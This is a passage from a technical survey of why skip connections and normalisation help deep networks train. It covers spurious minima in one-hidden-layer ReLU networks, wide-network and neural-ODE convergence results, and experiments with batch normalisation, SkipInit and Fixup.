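where σ is the ReLU, each w_i is a vector of length 1 and there are no biases. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and uncorrelated entries of variance one, and the loss is the squared error over the whole distribution. The theorem assumes that the teacher's output weights are positive, that its weight vectors lie in a single plane and that the student has at least as many hidden units. Then every local minimum at which the student's output weights are non-negative has zero loss.

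Without the linear term, the loss can have spurious local minima. One example is a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units, each with output weight 1, whose weight vectors point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student width from three up, the loss has a spurious local minimum with all output weights positive. At width three, this minimum is an isolated point. For larger widths, Zimmermann and colleagues split one of its units into several copies and divide the original output weight among them, and the result is still a local minimum. Adding a linear term removes these spurious minima.

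The reason is a way of splitting the ReLU into two parts:

σ(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

A ReLU network is therefore a network of absolute values plus a linear map, ½(s₁w₁ + … + s_nw_n)·x. The absolute-value part gives the same output for x and −x, while the linear part changes sign, so under a symmetric distribution the errors in the two parts are uncorrelated. The loss then splits into a sum. Without the skip, it is

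(loss of the absolute-value part) + ⅛‖Σ s_iw_i − Σ t_kv_k‖²

where the t_k and v_k are the teacher's weights. The hidden units have to fit both terms at once, and a change that improves one can make the other worse. With the skip, the second term becomes half the squared distance between b and the value that cancels the linear error. Training can bring this to zero by changing b alone, which leaves the hidden units free to fit the absolute-value part.

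The conflict appears even with one input and one hidden unit. Suppose the teacher computes σ(x) and the student's unit points in the opposite direction, so that it computes sσ(−x). The absolute-value term of the loss is ⅛(s − 1)², which is smallest at s = 1, and the linear term is ⅛(s + 1)², which is smallest at s = −1. Their sum, ¼(s² + 1), is smallest at s = 0, where the loss is ¼. This is a spurious local minimum, because no small change can reverse the unit's direction. With a skip bx, the loss is zero at s = 1 and b = 1, because x + σ(−x) = σ(x).

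The proof of the general theorem then studies only the absolute-value network:

1. At any local minimum with non-negative output weights, every student unit that contributes to the output points in a direction within the plane of the teacher's weight vectors. This reduces the problem to two dimensions.
2. A unit with output weight zero can look for improvements in every nearby direction. If it finds none, the fit is already exact.
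3. An absolute value does not distinguish w from −w, so each unit corresponds to a line through the origin. At a spurious minimum, the student's lines and the teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle. This is impossible if the student has more units than the teacher.
4. If the numbers are equal, the alternating pattern always has a direction of negative curvature, so it is not a local minimum.

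Generative AI did much of the proof search, and the proof checker Lean has verified the results. Zhou, Ge and Jin had already used the same split in 2021 to show that gradient descent converges if the initial loss is small enough.

The theorem does not cover local minima where some of the student's output weights are negative, and it allows bad saddle points. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary, but step 3 of their proof depends on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious equivalent in higher dimensions. For finite datasets, they prove only that a minimum has zero loss if it is the lowest point within some fixed radius and the inputs are close enough to Gaussian. The absence of biases also matters, because the switched-off units in the previous section had negative biases and a linear skip does not switch them on.

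### Classification with one input

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, reach every first-order optimal point and allow biases, but their inputs are single numbers. Each input has a label of 1 or −1, and the network computes

a₀x + b₀ + a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_mx + b_m)

Training minimises ½Σ(a_j² + w_j²), the size of the hidden weights, while keeping the output at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones. The objective does not penalise the weights of the skip connection a₀x + b₀.

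In a constrained problem, the gradient need not be zero at a solution, because the constraints may prevent the objective from decreasing further. The counterpart of a critical point is a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point, which meets the problem's first-order optimality conditions. Drabik and colleagues prove that with the free skip, every KKT point is a global minimum at any width, provided the label changes at least three times along the line. If the objective also includes the hidden biases, the theorem still holds under an extra condition on where the data lie relative to zero.

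The skip connection changes only the optimisation landscape. The lowest objective value and the functions that attain it are the same with or without it. In the six-point example, by contrast, the shortcut let the network represent more functions.

In one example, the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 have labels 1, −1, 1 and −1. The best function passes through all four points, with slopes −2, 1 and −2 between them. A hidden unit that changes the slope by |a_jw_j| adds ½(a_j² + w_j²), which is at least |a_jw_j|, to the objective. If the skip connection is unpenalised, the smallest penalty for a function is therefore the total absolute change in its slope. Here the slope changes by 3 at −1 and by 3 again at 1, so the objective is 6.

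Without a skip connection, a network with four hidden units can get stuck at an objective value of 11. Suppose the unit with its kink at −1 is on to the right of the kink, and the unit with its kink at 1 is on to the left. Together they give slopes of 3, 6 and 3, each 5 more than the required −2, 1 and −2. The other two units have their kinks outside the data, one on each side, so both are on for all four points. They act as a skip connection by supplying a straight line of slope −5, which adds 5 to the objective.

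A network without a skip can also reach an objective value of 6, by sharing each bend between two units that face opposite ways. But no small change leads there from 11, because an inner unit would have to reverse direction. The outer kinks can sit anywhere beyond the data without changing the objective, so the points at 11 form a plateau, and there is another plateau at 7. With a free skip, the network can move the linear part of its function onto the skip and shrink the outer units, so neither plateau consists of KKT points any longer.

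The proof relies on the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which also follows from writing σ(z) as |z|/2 + z/2. Flipping the sign of a hidden unit's input changes the function by a linear term, which the skip connection cancels. Both 2026 theorems therefore work because a free linear term makes the sign of a hidden unit's input irrelevant.

Drabik and colleagues extend the theorem to the logistic loss with a small penalty on the weights, where every stationary point that classifies all the data correctly is a global minimum. The condition on correct classification is necessary because the gradient is also zero when all the hidden weights are zero and the skip connection is the best linear classifier. That network misclassifies some of the data, since a straight line crosses zero at most once and the labels change at least three times. In the constrained problem, the constraints rule out such points.

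They also trained networks with Adam on random datasets, using 60 random seeds for each setting and comparing only the runs that classified everything correctly. Networks with a skip connection consistently reached the global minimum or came close. The best runs without one also reached it, but the average and worst runs usually ended well above it.

### One skip or a chain of them

The 2026 theorems cover networks with only one hidden layer, so depth plays no role. A single skip connection with trained weights runs from the input to the output, and nothing has to stay close to the identity. This skip fits the linear part of the task, whereas Hardt and Ma use the identity to keep every layer invertible.

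The two settings coincide for a network with a single residual block and a trained output layer, wᵀ(x + Vσ(Ux)). As long as w is not zero, wᵀV can be any vector, so the network is equivalent to a linear skip plus a hidden layer with free output weights, and the local minima of the two correspond. Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem therefore covers one block of this form, if its other assumptions hold.

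This result does not extend to a chain of residual blocks. In a block x + V ReLU(Ux + s), the identity map is fixed, so it cannot cancel the linear term ½VUx that the hidden units produce, and the next block transforms the remainder nonlinearly. Zimmermann and colleagues note that their method depends on an exact formula for the correlation between two ReLU units under Gaussian inputs. Deeper networks have no such formula, and how a learned skip connection affects their landscape remains an open question.

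## Does making a nonlinear network very wide restore a guarantee?

The exact results for one hidden layer do not extend to deep networks, whose landscapes contain bad critical points. Theorists have instead proved that gradient descent, from a suitable random start, never reaches these points. Du and Hu did this for wide linear networks, and the argument also works for nonlinear ones, but they must be much wider.

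### Why a very wide network stays near its start

A hidden layer of m linear units with a single input shows the mechanism. At x = 1 the output is

f = (a₁w₁ + … + a_mw_m)/√m

and the loss is (1 − f)². With m = 1 this is the earlier loss with a saddle at the origin. At any width, the only bad critical point is the one where every weight is zero.

If the weights start as standard normal random numbers, they are about √(2m) away from the saddle. The initial output is random and typically of size 1, so training has to change it by about 1. The gradient of f has length about √2, so the weights need to move a total distance of only about 0.7, whatever the width. With one unit, the saddle is about 1.4 away, so training could easily reach it. With 10,000 units, it is about 141 away, and each weight moves by only about 0.005.

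Over such a short move, the gradient of f changes by about half a per cent, so f is almost linear in the weights. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) gives the same reason for deep feedforward networks, where, within any fixed distance of the initial weights, the second derivatives of the outputs tend to zero as the width grows.

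With n training examples, let e be the vector of prediction errors. As in Du and Hu's proof, a gradient step of small size η multiplies e by approximately I − ηG, where G is an n × n Gram matrix. Its entry for two examples is the inner product of the gradients of their predictions. For the loss L = ½‖e‖², the squared gradient norm is eᵀGe, which is at least 2λL if λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G. So a gradient-dominance inequality holds wherever λ is bounded away from zero. The rest of the proof follows Bartlett and colleagues' argument for small initial losses, except that G, rather than the layers, has to stay close to its starting point, which for the layers was the identity.

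The argument requires λ to be positive at the start, but λ is zero in the earlier three-point example, where the block can add only straight lines. Adding a hidden unit, ReLU(x − 2) with output weight zero, would let training change the prediction at 3 alone, and the loss would start to fall again. A wide random layer has many such units, so it can correct any pattern of errors.

### What the identity path buys

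Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, carry out this argument for networks with H layers of width m. Their residual layer is

x + (c/(H√m)) σ(Wx)

where c is a constant below 1 and σ is a smooth activation that is not a polynomial. W starts with standard normal entries, and descent trains every layer. If the width is at least of order n⁴H², ignoring factors that depend on the data, the loss falls below ε in order n² log(1/ε) steps with high probability. For plain networks, their bounds on the width and the number of steps both contain a factor that grows exponentially with H.

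The difference comes from how errors build up. At finite width, G differs slightly from its infinite-width limit, the neural tangent kernel, and each layer can magnify this error. If each plain layer doubles it, 30 layers multiply it by about a billion. A residual layer with a correction of order 1/H multiplies it by only about 1 + 1/H, so 30 layers multiply it by about 2.7. Corrections of size c/ℓ keep the constant in inequality (2.3) from vanishing in the same way. A plain layer could not be scaled down this far without losing the signal.

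This comparison overstates the importance of the identity path because it is between two upper bounds. Du and colleagues say in a footnote that plain networks do not necessarily need exponential width. In concurrent work, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song obtained a width of order n³⁰H³⁰ for ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, with or without residual connections. *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues, 2022) concludes that it is unclear what skip connections contribute to these results.

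The network does not have to be so wide, either. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, prove convergence when the number of weights grows only linearly with the number of examples, and show that this rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Their result applies to deep networks in general, so it does not show an advantage for residual ones.

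A more serious objection is that if the weights barely move, the features (the quantities that hidden layers compute from the input) stay close to their random initial values, and training amounts to linear regression on them. This is the lazy learning described earlier for linear networks. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, says that this approximation reflects real training poorly because it predicts little feature learning and poor performance on new data.

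### Branches that are linear in their weights

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2021), in *On global convergence of ResNets*, simplify the block so that the weights can move further. Each block adds Wφ(x), where φ is a fixed set of nonlinear features, and gradient descent trains only W. They also let the number of layers go to infinity while each correction shrinks to zero. The hidden state z then follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dz/dt = W_tφ(z), where t runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Such a model is called a neural ODE. A fixed matrix A maps the input to the hidden state, and a fixed matrix B maps the hidden state to the output.

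With N examples and the squared loss, they prove

‖∇L‖² ≥ (2/N) σ_min(B)² λ e^(−2κR) L

where R is the overall size of the trained weights, κ measures how fast the features can vary, and λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the features' Gram matrix. The proof has three steps:

1. Different solutions of a differential equation never merge, so examples that start apart stay apart. Their distance shrinks by at most a factor of e^(κR).
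2. The error signal that passes back from the output also shrinks by at most e^(κR).
3. If the features of different examples are linearly independent, the examples' contributions to the gradient for W cannot cancel.

So there are no bad critical points at finite weights. The inequality closely resembles (2.3), with λ in place of σ_min(Σ). In an infinitely deep network, every layer is infinitesimally close to the identity, so the corrections need no separate bound.

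The result still relies on linearity, however, in the weights instead of the inputs. Because each block is linear in W, no other trained matrix in the block multiplies W's gradient, which rules out the bad critical point that a two-matrix block has at zero weights. The features must also separate the examples, so each block needs at least N features. These extra parameters solve the problem that Bartlett and colleagues found, because with N independent features the weights can make any change to a layer's output on the N training inputs.

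Descent can still fail, because the weights can grow without limit while the constant shrinks to zero. Suppose each block adds a multiple of its scalar input, so that the network computes e^w x. If the target is −x and the only example is x = 1, the loss is ½(e^w + 1)². Its slope is never zero, but descent pushes w towards minus infinity and the loss towards ½. The squared slope is exactly 2e^(2w) times the loss, and this exponential factor goes to zero as w decreases.

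Barboni and colleagues therefore prove convergence only if the initial loss is small enough. One way to arrange this is to use large input and output maps on separate coordinates, as Zou and colleagues did for linear networks, but this pushes training back towards the lazy regime. With random features, the theorem requires the number of features in each block to grow as q⁸ + qN², up to logarithms, where q is the hidden dimension.

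In practice, engineers train both matrices of a block. *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* (2024) covers this case. Saddles can return when both matrices are trained, for example if the hidden units' weights do not point in enough different directions. Gradient flow still converges to a global minimum if there are enough well-spread units and the initial loss is small enough.

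### Does a real network follow the differential equation?

Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, work with a finite number of layers L, and train both matrices in each block

x + (1/(L√m)) Vσ(Wx/√q)

The initialisation sets every V to zero and gives every layer the same random W. The layers between the input and output maps therefore start as the identity, but this is not a critical point, because the gradient for V is generally nonzero. Neighbouring layers start equal and their differences stay of order 1/L during training, so the network keeps approximating a neural ODE.

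A local gradient-dominance inequality holds if the width m is at least a constant times the number of examples n and the number of layers is at least of order √(nq). This width requirement is a great improvement on n⁴. Convergence to zero loss also requires small target values. The inequality holds only while each layer's weights stay within a distance of order 1/√(nq) of their initial values, so the hidden features hardly change.

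Starting every layer with the same W also lowered accuracy in their CIFAR-10 experiments with a smooth activation. These networks reached 79.9% test accuracy, compared with 85.7% when each layer started with its own random weights. With ReLU the two starts were almost equally accurate (88.1% and 88.4%), but neither left weights that varied smoothly from layer to layer, so the trained networks no longer approximated an ODE.

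Mean-field analyses take a different limit, replacing the hidden units in each block with a probability distribution over units, as if the block were infinitely wide. The distribution can then include units pointing in every direction, which resembles Bartlett and colleagues' suggestion of letting layers grow. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer ResNets with Homogeneous Activation Functions* (Ding, 2021) reports convergence to the global minimum for certain activations. According to Barboni and colleagues, however, this line of work, which includes *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond* (2020), assumes that training converges and shows only that its limit is then a global minimum. That assumption is hard to justify, since even linear residual networks can fail to converge.

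### Keeping every branch small

MacDonald and colleagues' proof doesn't require large width. It bounds the smallest eigenvalue of G from below by multiplying bounds for the individual layers. The resulting bound is positive if the first layer can change its output freely on every example and each later layer's Jacobian passes those changes on without losing any. Hardt and Ma's invertibility argument guarantees the second condition for any residual layer whose branch has a Jacobian with norm below 1.

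MacDonald and colleagues' bound holds for all weights, because they normalise the weight matrices to keep every branch's norm below 1. Switched-off units are not a problem, because the block then passes its input through unchanged and the first layer can still learn. They prove that gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to a global minimum from any starting weights, for any differentiable convex loss.

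The theorem is limited by the first layer, which is linear and so can change its output freely on every example only if the examples are linearly independent. There can then be no more examples than input dimensions, and a linear model can already fit any labels on such data. The paper calls the theorem impractical, but it is the only result here in which the identity path plays the same role as in Hardt and Ma's proof.

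The table applies the four guarantees to CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, and leaves out unknown constants. For comparison, He and colleagues' networks for this dataset have at most 64 channels per layer.

| Guarantee | Size it requires | Do features change? | Is the identity path essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 110 layers | width of about 10²³ | hardly | only for this proof's dependence on depth |
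| Barboni and colleagues, fixed φ | about 10²⁸ random features per block | φ is fixed, but its inputs change | yes, it keeps examples apart at any depth |
| Marion and colleagues | width of 50,000 and 12,000 layers | hardly | yes for the ODE, but linear width is also possible without it |
| MacDonald and colleagues | 50,000 input dimensions | yes, without limit on distance from the start | yes, it keeps every later layer invertible |

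### Finite width in 2025 and 2026

Earlier analyses of the mean-field limit let the number of hidden units per block, M, go to infinity while the dimension of the hidden state, D, stayed fixed. Real networks usually have M and D of similar size. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) shows that depth can replace width. A network with L blocks behaves as if it had LM units, because each block makes a small change and the random differences between blocks average out. With enough blocks, the network approaches the mean-field limit even if each block has only one unit.

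After a fixed number of gradient steps, the network's output differs from the limit by an amount of order 1/L + √(D/(LM)). If D = M, this is roughly 1/√L, so a network with 100 times as many blocks is about ten times closer to the limit.

The size of the corrections determines whether the network learns features. If it is of order √D/(LM), the weights inside each block move enough to change what the block computes. If it is much larger, the random initial weights dominate the updates and training becomes lazy. In the feature-learning regime, the network initially computes almost the identity between its input and output maps. Chizat cites experiments in which transformers, the networks behind language models, performed best in this regime.

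Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, let D grow as well. In the limit, training becomes ordinary gradient descent on a single neural ODE with Gaussian initial weights, whereas earlier descriptions of this limit involved the whole history of training. They also remove Chizat's condition that D be at most of order M, using a proof that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found from a single prompt.

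These results do well on the three tests. They cover realistic widths and feature learning, and the continuous limit depends on the identity path. But they describe the path of training only for a bounded number of steps and don't show that the loss reaches zero. A natural next step would be to prove that training converges in the limiting model, but for deep residual networks that learn features, the available results, like those of Barboni and colleagues, are local. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* calls global convergence "an open problem".

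Karimi and colleagues describe a parallel line of work on local gradient-dominance inequalities. The early versions, from 2019, assumed a very wide network that could fit its training data exactly and was trained with the squared loss. Later papers have relaxed each of these assumptions, but all of the inequalities still hold only locally.

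## What do experiments on real networks show?

No convergence proof so far covers the networks that engineers train in practice, so the evidence about them comes from training runs, including some by Hardt and Ma.

### Hardt and Ma's own test

Hardt and Ma built an image classifier almost entirely from the blocks in their Theorem 3.2. Each block computes x + C₂ ReLU(C₁x), where C₁ and C₂ are convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Their CIFAR network has one ordinary convolution, 27 blocks, an averaging step and a last layer with random weights that they never trained. It has 13.6 million trained weights and no batch normalisation or dropout (a regulariser that switches off random units during training). They trained it for about 50,000 steps from the small initial weights described earlier.

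The table gives test errors in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN (convolutions with dropout, no shortcuts) | 7.25 | 32.39 | 41.2 |
| Hardt and Ma | 6.38 | 24.64 | 35.29 |
| ResNet (He and colleagues) | 6.43 | 25.16 | 19.38 |
| DenseNet (a later design with denser shortcuts) | 3.74 | 19.25 | – |

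DenseNet had already beaten these scores when Hardt and Ma published. On CIFAR-10, their network and the ResNet differ by five test images out of 10,000, which is less than the usual variation between runs. The ResNet had only 1.7 million weights, about an eighth as many as Hardt and Ma's network.

The CIFAR results support the claim that a 55-convolution residual network can train well without normalisation if its blocks start close to the identity. They don't show that the identity is the cause, because Hardt and Ma report no run of the same network without shortcuts, and they say that small initial weights helped without giving figures for ordinary ones. The results also don't test Theorem 2.2, which concerns the critical points of linear networks.

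Results were worse on ImageNet. Hardt and Ma adapted a 34-layer ResNet that had an error of 25.03%, and their version reached 35.29% despite its 35.7 million weights. (The 19.38% in the table belongs to a 152-layer ResNet, so 25.03% is the fairer comparison.) The network underfitted, meaning it did badly on its own training data, although identity parameterisation is supposed to make training data easier to fit. Hardt and Ma thought that a larger model and a better learning-rate schedule would help, but did not try them.

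### Does batch normalisation work by smoothing the loss?

Hardt and Ma saw batch normalisation as a partial way to let layers express the identity transformation, while Ioffe and Szegedy credited it with reducing internal covariate shift. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation on VGG, a convolutional network without shortcuts, trained on CIFAR-10.

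In one experiment, researchers added random noise after every normalisation layer, with a mean and variance that changed at each training step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the unnormalised one. Adding the same noise to the unnormalised network stopped it from training at all.

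They also measured the shift directly, as the change in a layer's gradient when the earlier layers take their step. In a 25-layer linear network trained on the full dataset, the gradients before and after that step were almost the same without normalisation, but adding normalisation made them almost unrelated. The normalised network still reached a much lower loss.

Their own explanation is that normalisation makes the loss surface smoother. At each training step they moved along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times as much in the unnormalised network as in the normalised one. If the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, gradient descent can take larger steps. Three other ways of rescaling the activations gave similar smoothness and training speed, so the effect doesn't depend on fixing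 the variance.

None of this involves the identity map, and a VGG network has no identity path. In residual networks, batch normalisation has an additional effect that does involve the identity map.

### Normalisation shrinks the residual branch

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated the size of the signal in a residual network at initialisation. With standard initial weights, the output of the residual branch, which computes the block's correction, has about the same variance as its input.

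- **Without normalisation**, the branch adds as much variance as the skip path already carries, so the variance doubles at every block. After 100 blocks it is about 10³⁰.
- **With normalisation inside the branch**, the branch's output has variance of about 1, whatever comes in. The variance on the skip path therefore grows by 1 per block. At the 50th block, the skip path carries a variance of about 50 and the branch adds 1, or 2% of the total.

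Most blocks in a deep normalised network start close to the identity, even if the weights aren't chosen to be small. The typical branch is smaller than the skip path by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of blocks.

If this is why normalisation helps, then scaling down the branch without normalisation should work just as well. De and Smith's method, SkipInit, replaces each normalised branch F(x) with αF(x), where F has no normalisation and α is a single trained number. They trained networks of 16 to 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and a dash means training failed at every learning rate.

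| Branch | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| No normalisation, α starts at 1 | 93.0 | – | – |
| No normalisation, each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | – |
| No normalisation, α starts at 1/√d | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| No normalisation, α starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |

The third row is the most informative because dividing by √2 keeps the signal at a constant size but leaves the block far from the identity, with the branch and the skip path contributing equally. Training got worse at 100 layers and failed at 1,000. De and Smith also tried putting normalisation on the skip path, where it doesn't shrink the branch relative to the skip path, and those networks failed at large depths too.

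When α is zero, each residual block computes exactly the identity, but the starting point is not a critical point as long as the loss has a nonzero gradient with respect to α, which it usually does. By contrast, a block x + V ReLU(Ux) without α has zero gradient with respect to U and V when both matrices are zero, so gradient descent cannot change them.

These results are the best experimental support for Hardt and Ma's general principle, though not for their inequality. Suppose each layer of a 1,000-layer linear network has a correction of norm 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032, the size that De and Smith found sufficient. With uncorrelated inputs of variance one, the constant in (2.3) is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. The inequality assumes the worst case, in which every layer shrinks the same vector as much as a correction of that norm can. Random branches point in different directions, so their effects mostly don't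 add up in this way.

### Are large learning rates the point?

De and Smith disagree with Santurkar and colleagues about the main benefit of normalisation in residual networks. If the main benefit were the ability to take larger steps, normalisation should help only when the best learning rate is near the largest stable one. De and Smith tested this prediction on a 16-layer residual network across a wide range of batch sizes.

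With small batches, the best learning rates were about the same with and without normalisation, and far below the rate at which training became unstable, but the normalised network did better. SkipInit closed much of the gap in test accuracy and reached a lower training loss than normalisation for batches of up to about 1,000 examples. With very large batches, the best learning rate was at the stability limit, and the normalised network did better because its limit was higher.

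ImageNet gave the same pattern. At a batch size of 256, a 50-layer residual network reached 75.0% accuracy with batch normalisation and 74.9% with SkipInit. At 4,096, it reached 74.9% and 70.8%. So the smoothing from batch normalisation is real and matters for large batches, while the ability to train deep networks depends on the size of the residual branch. I would not expect the finding about depth to transfer to the VGG experiments, since a network without shortcuts has no residual branch for normalisation to shrink.

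### Fixup

A year earlier, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) had removed normalisation using a different argument in *Fixup Initialization*. Ma also co-authored the Hardt-Ma theorem. They considered how much the network's output changes in one training step. The changes from different branches tend to point the same way, so with L branches each one should contribute about 1/L of the total.

For example, in a branch a₁a₂x with two scalar weights, a gradient step on a₂ changes the output in proportion to (a₁x)². If a₂ starts at zero and a₁ at 1/√L, each of the L branches contributes a change proportional to 1/L, so the total change doesn't depend on depth. Fixup applies this rule to real branches by initialising the last layer of each to zero and scaling down the initial weights of the other layers. It also adds a few scalar biases and multipliers.

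After one pass over CIFAR-10 at the standard learning rate, Fixup matched batch normalisation at every depth up to 10,000 layers. Dividing each block by √2 stopped working at that rate beyond 100 layers. On ImageNet, the errors of a 50-layer network were as follows:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 23.6% |
| No normalisation, standard initial weights | 31.5% |
| Fixup | 27.6% |
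| Fixup with Mixup | 24.0% |
| Batch normalisation with Mixup | 23.3% |

Mixup is a regulariser that trains on blends of pairs of images. Fixup alone had a lower *training* error than batch normalisation, so its higher test error came from overfitting. Hardt and Ma had the opposite problem on ImageNet.

The scalar rule also suggests that small initial weights may have slowed Hardt and Ma's network. They made the weights of both convolutions at least 24 times smaller than usual, so in the 27-block CIFAR network each branch's first updates are at least ten times smaller than under Fixup, which makes early training stable but slow. Zhang and colleagues describe Fixup as consistent with Hardt and Ma's theory, but conclude that the scale needs "more delicate control".

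The two normalisation-free methods have different explanations. Zhang and colleagues consider the scaling of the inner layers essential, while De and Smith found that either that scaling or the zero last layer, both of which shrink the residual branch, was enough in networks with a clean skip path.

Fixup also worked in transformers, which normally use layer normalisation, which rescales the features of one example at a time. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, the transformer scored 34.5 with Fixup and 34.2 with layer normalisation on a German-English benchmark, and 29.3 with either on a larger English-German one. De and Smith argue that their analysis covers transformers that normalise inside the branch, so shrinking the branch should be the relevant effect there too. These translation models are very small by 2026 standards, so the scores are weak evidence about current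 language models.

### Other explanations for residual connections

**Smoother loss surfaces.** Li and colleagues, who ran the CIFAR-10 comparison of networks with and without shortcuts, also plotted the loss around trained networks over a plane defined by two random directions in weight space. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make the same function look sharp or flat, so they first scaled each filter in the random directions to the size of the matching filter in the network. As depth increased, the plots changed from nearly convex to chaotic for networks without shortcuts but stayed smooth for networks with them.

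A plane is a very thin slice of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. At a saddle that curves up in 999 directions and down in one, all by the same amount, a random direction has an average curvature of 0.998 times the upward value, so the plot would look like a bowl. The plots also show only the area around the point where training ended, not the path to it. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) raises a more specific objection.

 

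That paper reports that chaotic surfaces appear almost only in badly trained networks or where the loss is worse than random guessing. A better-trained 56-layer network without shortcuts reached 87.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and nearly all the chaotic regions around it had a higher loss than random guessing gives. Training starts near that loss and reduces it, so it would seldom enter those regions unless its steps were too large.

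Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, attribute the slow training of deep plain networks to singularities, points where some weights stop affecting the output. If a hidden unit's incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights have no effect, and if two units are identical, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. The loss is flat in some directions at these points, which slows learning. They trained 20-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-100 and estimated what fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues were close to zero. Early in training, plain networks had the largest fraction and learned most slowly, while networks with extra shortcuts had the smallest and learned fastest. Among 100 plain networks that differed only in their random seeds and batches, the ten worst were also closer to singularities than the ten best.

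In an experiment aimed directly at Hardt and Ma, Orhan and Pitkow subtracted the identity from the residual network's initial weight matrices, which should cancel the shortcuts at the start of training. Training suffered only slightly, and they concluded that a good starting point can't fully explain why shortcuts help. The subtraction cancels the shortcut exactly in linear layers but not in their ReLU blocks, because ReLU(Wx − x) + x is the larger of Wx and x in each entry, whereas a plain layer gives the larger of Wx and 0. The network therefore kept much of its shortcut.

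In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi and colleagues compared a network's gradients for different inputs. In plain networks, the correlation between these gradients decays exponentially with depth, until they look like white noise and a step that helps one example does not help similar ones. With skip connections, the correlation decays much more slowly. They also found that deep networks without shortcuts become trainable if they start out as nearly linear functions. De and Smith doubt that near-linearity is enough, since even deep linear networks are hard to train from ordinary random weights. The dispute concerns the start of training, where a network near the identity would meet both sides' conditions.

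In 2016 Veit and colleagues pointed out that a signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with 54 blocks contains 2⁵⁴ paths, about 18 quadrillion. Dherin and Munn (2025) recount in *On residual network depth* that Veit and colleagues tested this view by deleting single blocks from trained networks. Accuracy fell only a little in residual networks and collapsed in plain ones. De and Smith's calculation suggests that the short paths, which pass through few blocks, carry most of the gradient because small branches make long paths weak. Deleting a block that is nearly the identity should also do little harm, so the deletion test cannot distinguish the many-paths account from the near-identity one.

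### How small should a branch be?

Dherin and Munn turned the picture of many paths into a formula. For n blocks of the form x + λF_i(x), they expand the network's output in powers of λ:

x + λ Σ F_i(x) + λ² Σ F_j′(x)F_i(x) + …

where the second sum runs over pairs of blocks with i before j, and F_j′ is the Jacobian of F_j. The number of terms grows quickly with depth, and Dherin and Munn blame this growth for the exploding signals that normalisation keeps in check. Choosing λ = 1/n turns the first sum into an average. They tested three scales on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or a learning-rate schedule. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

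| Branch | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, batch normalisation | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| λ = 1, no normalisation | 85.2 | – | – |
| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

Their formula suggests λ = 1/n, but 1/√n did better at every depth. Counting terms is misleading because the outputs of random branches don't line up with their inputs. If every branch returned its own input, 1,000 blocks would multiply the input by (1 + λ)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 2.7 for λ = 1/n and 3 × 10¹³ for λ = 1/√n. With random branches, the squared lengths add instead, so for λ = 1/√n the squared length of the signal grows by a factor of only (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, again about 2.7.

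A scale closer to zero was not always better, because blocks that stay very close to the identity are stable but learn little. In a 16-block network, the training loss stayed above 1 when the scale λ was zero, because only the first and last parts of the network could learn. The loss fell as λ rose, but training diverged at the values Dherin and Munn tried above 1/√n. They left transformers for later work.

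Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, approaches the same question through Lyapunov exponents, which give the average logarithmic growth rate per layer of a small disturbance. An exponent of zero means that disturbances keep their size, as they do under the identity. He models the layers as independent random draws with smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. He claims that adding a shortcut always brings the exponents closer to zero, but reports no experiments.

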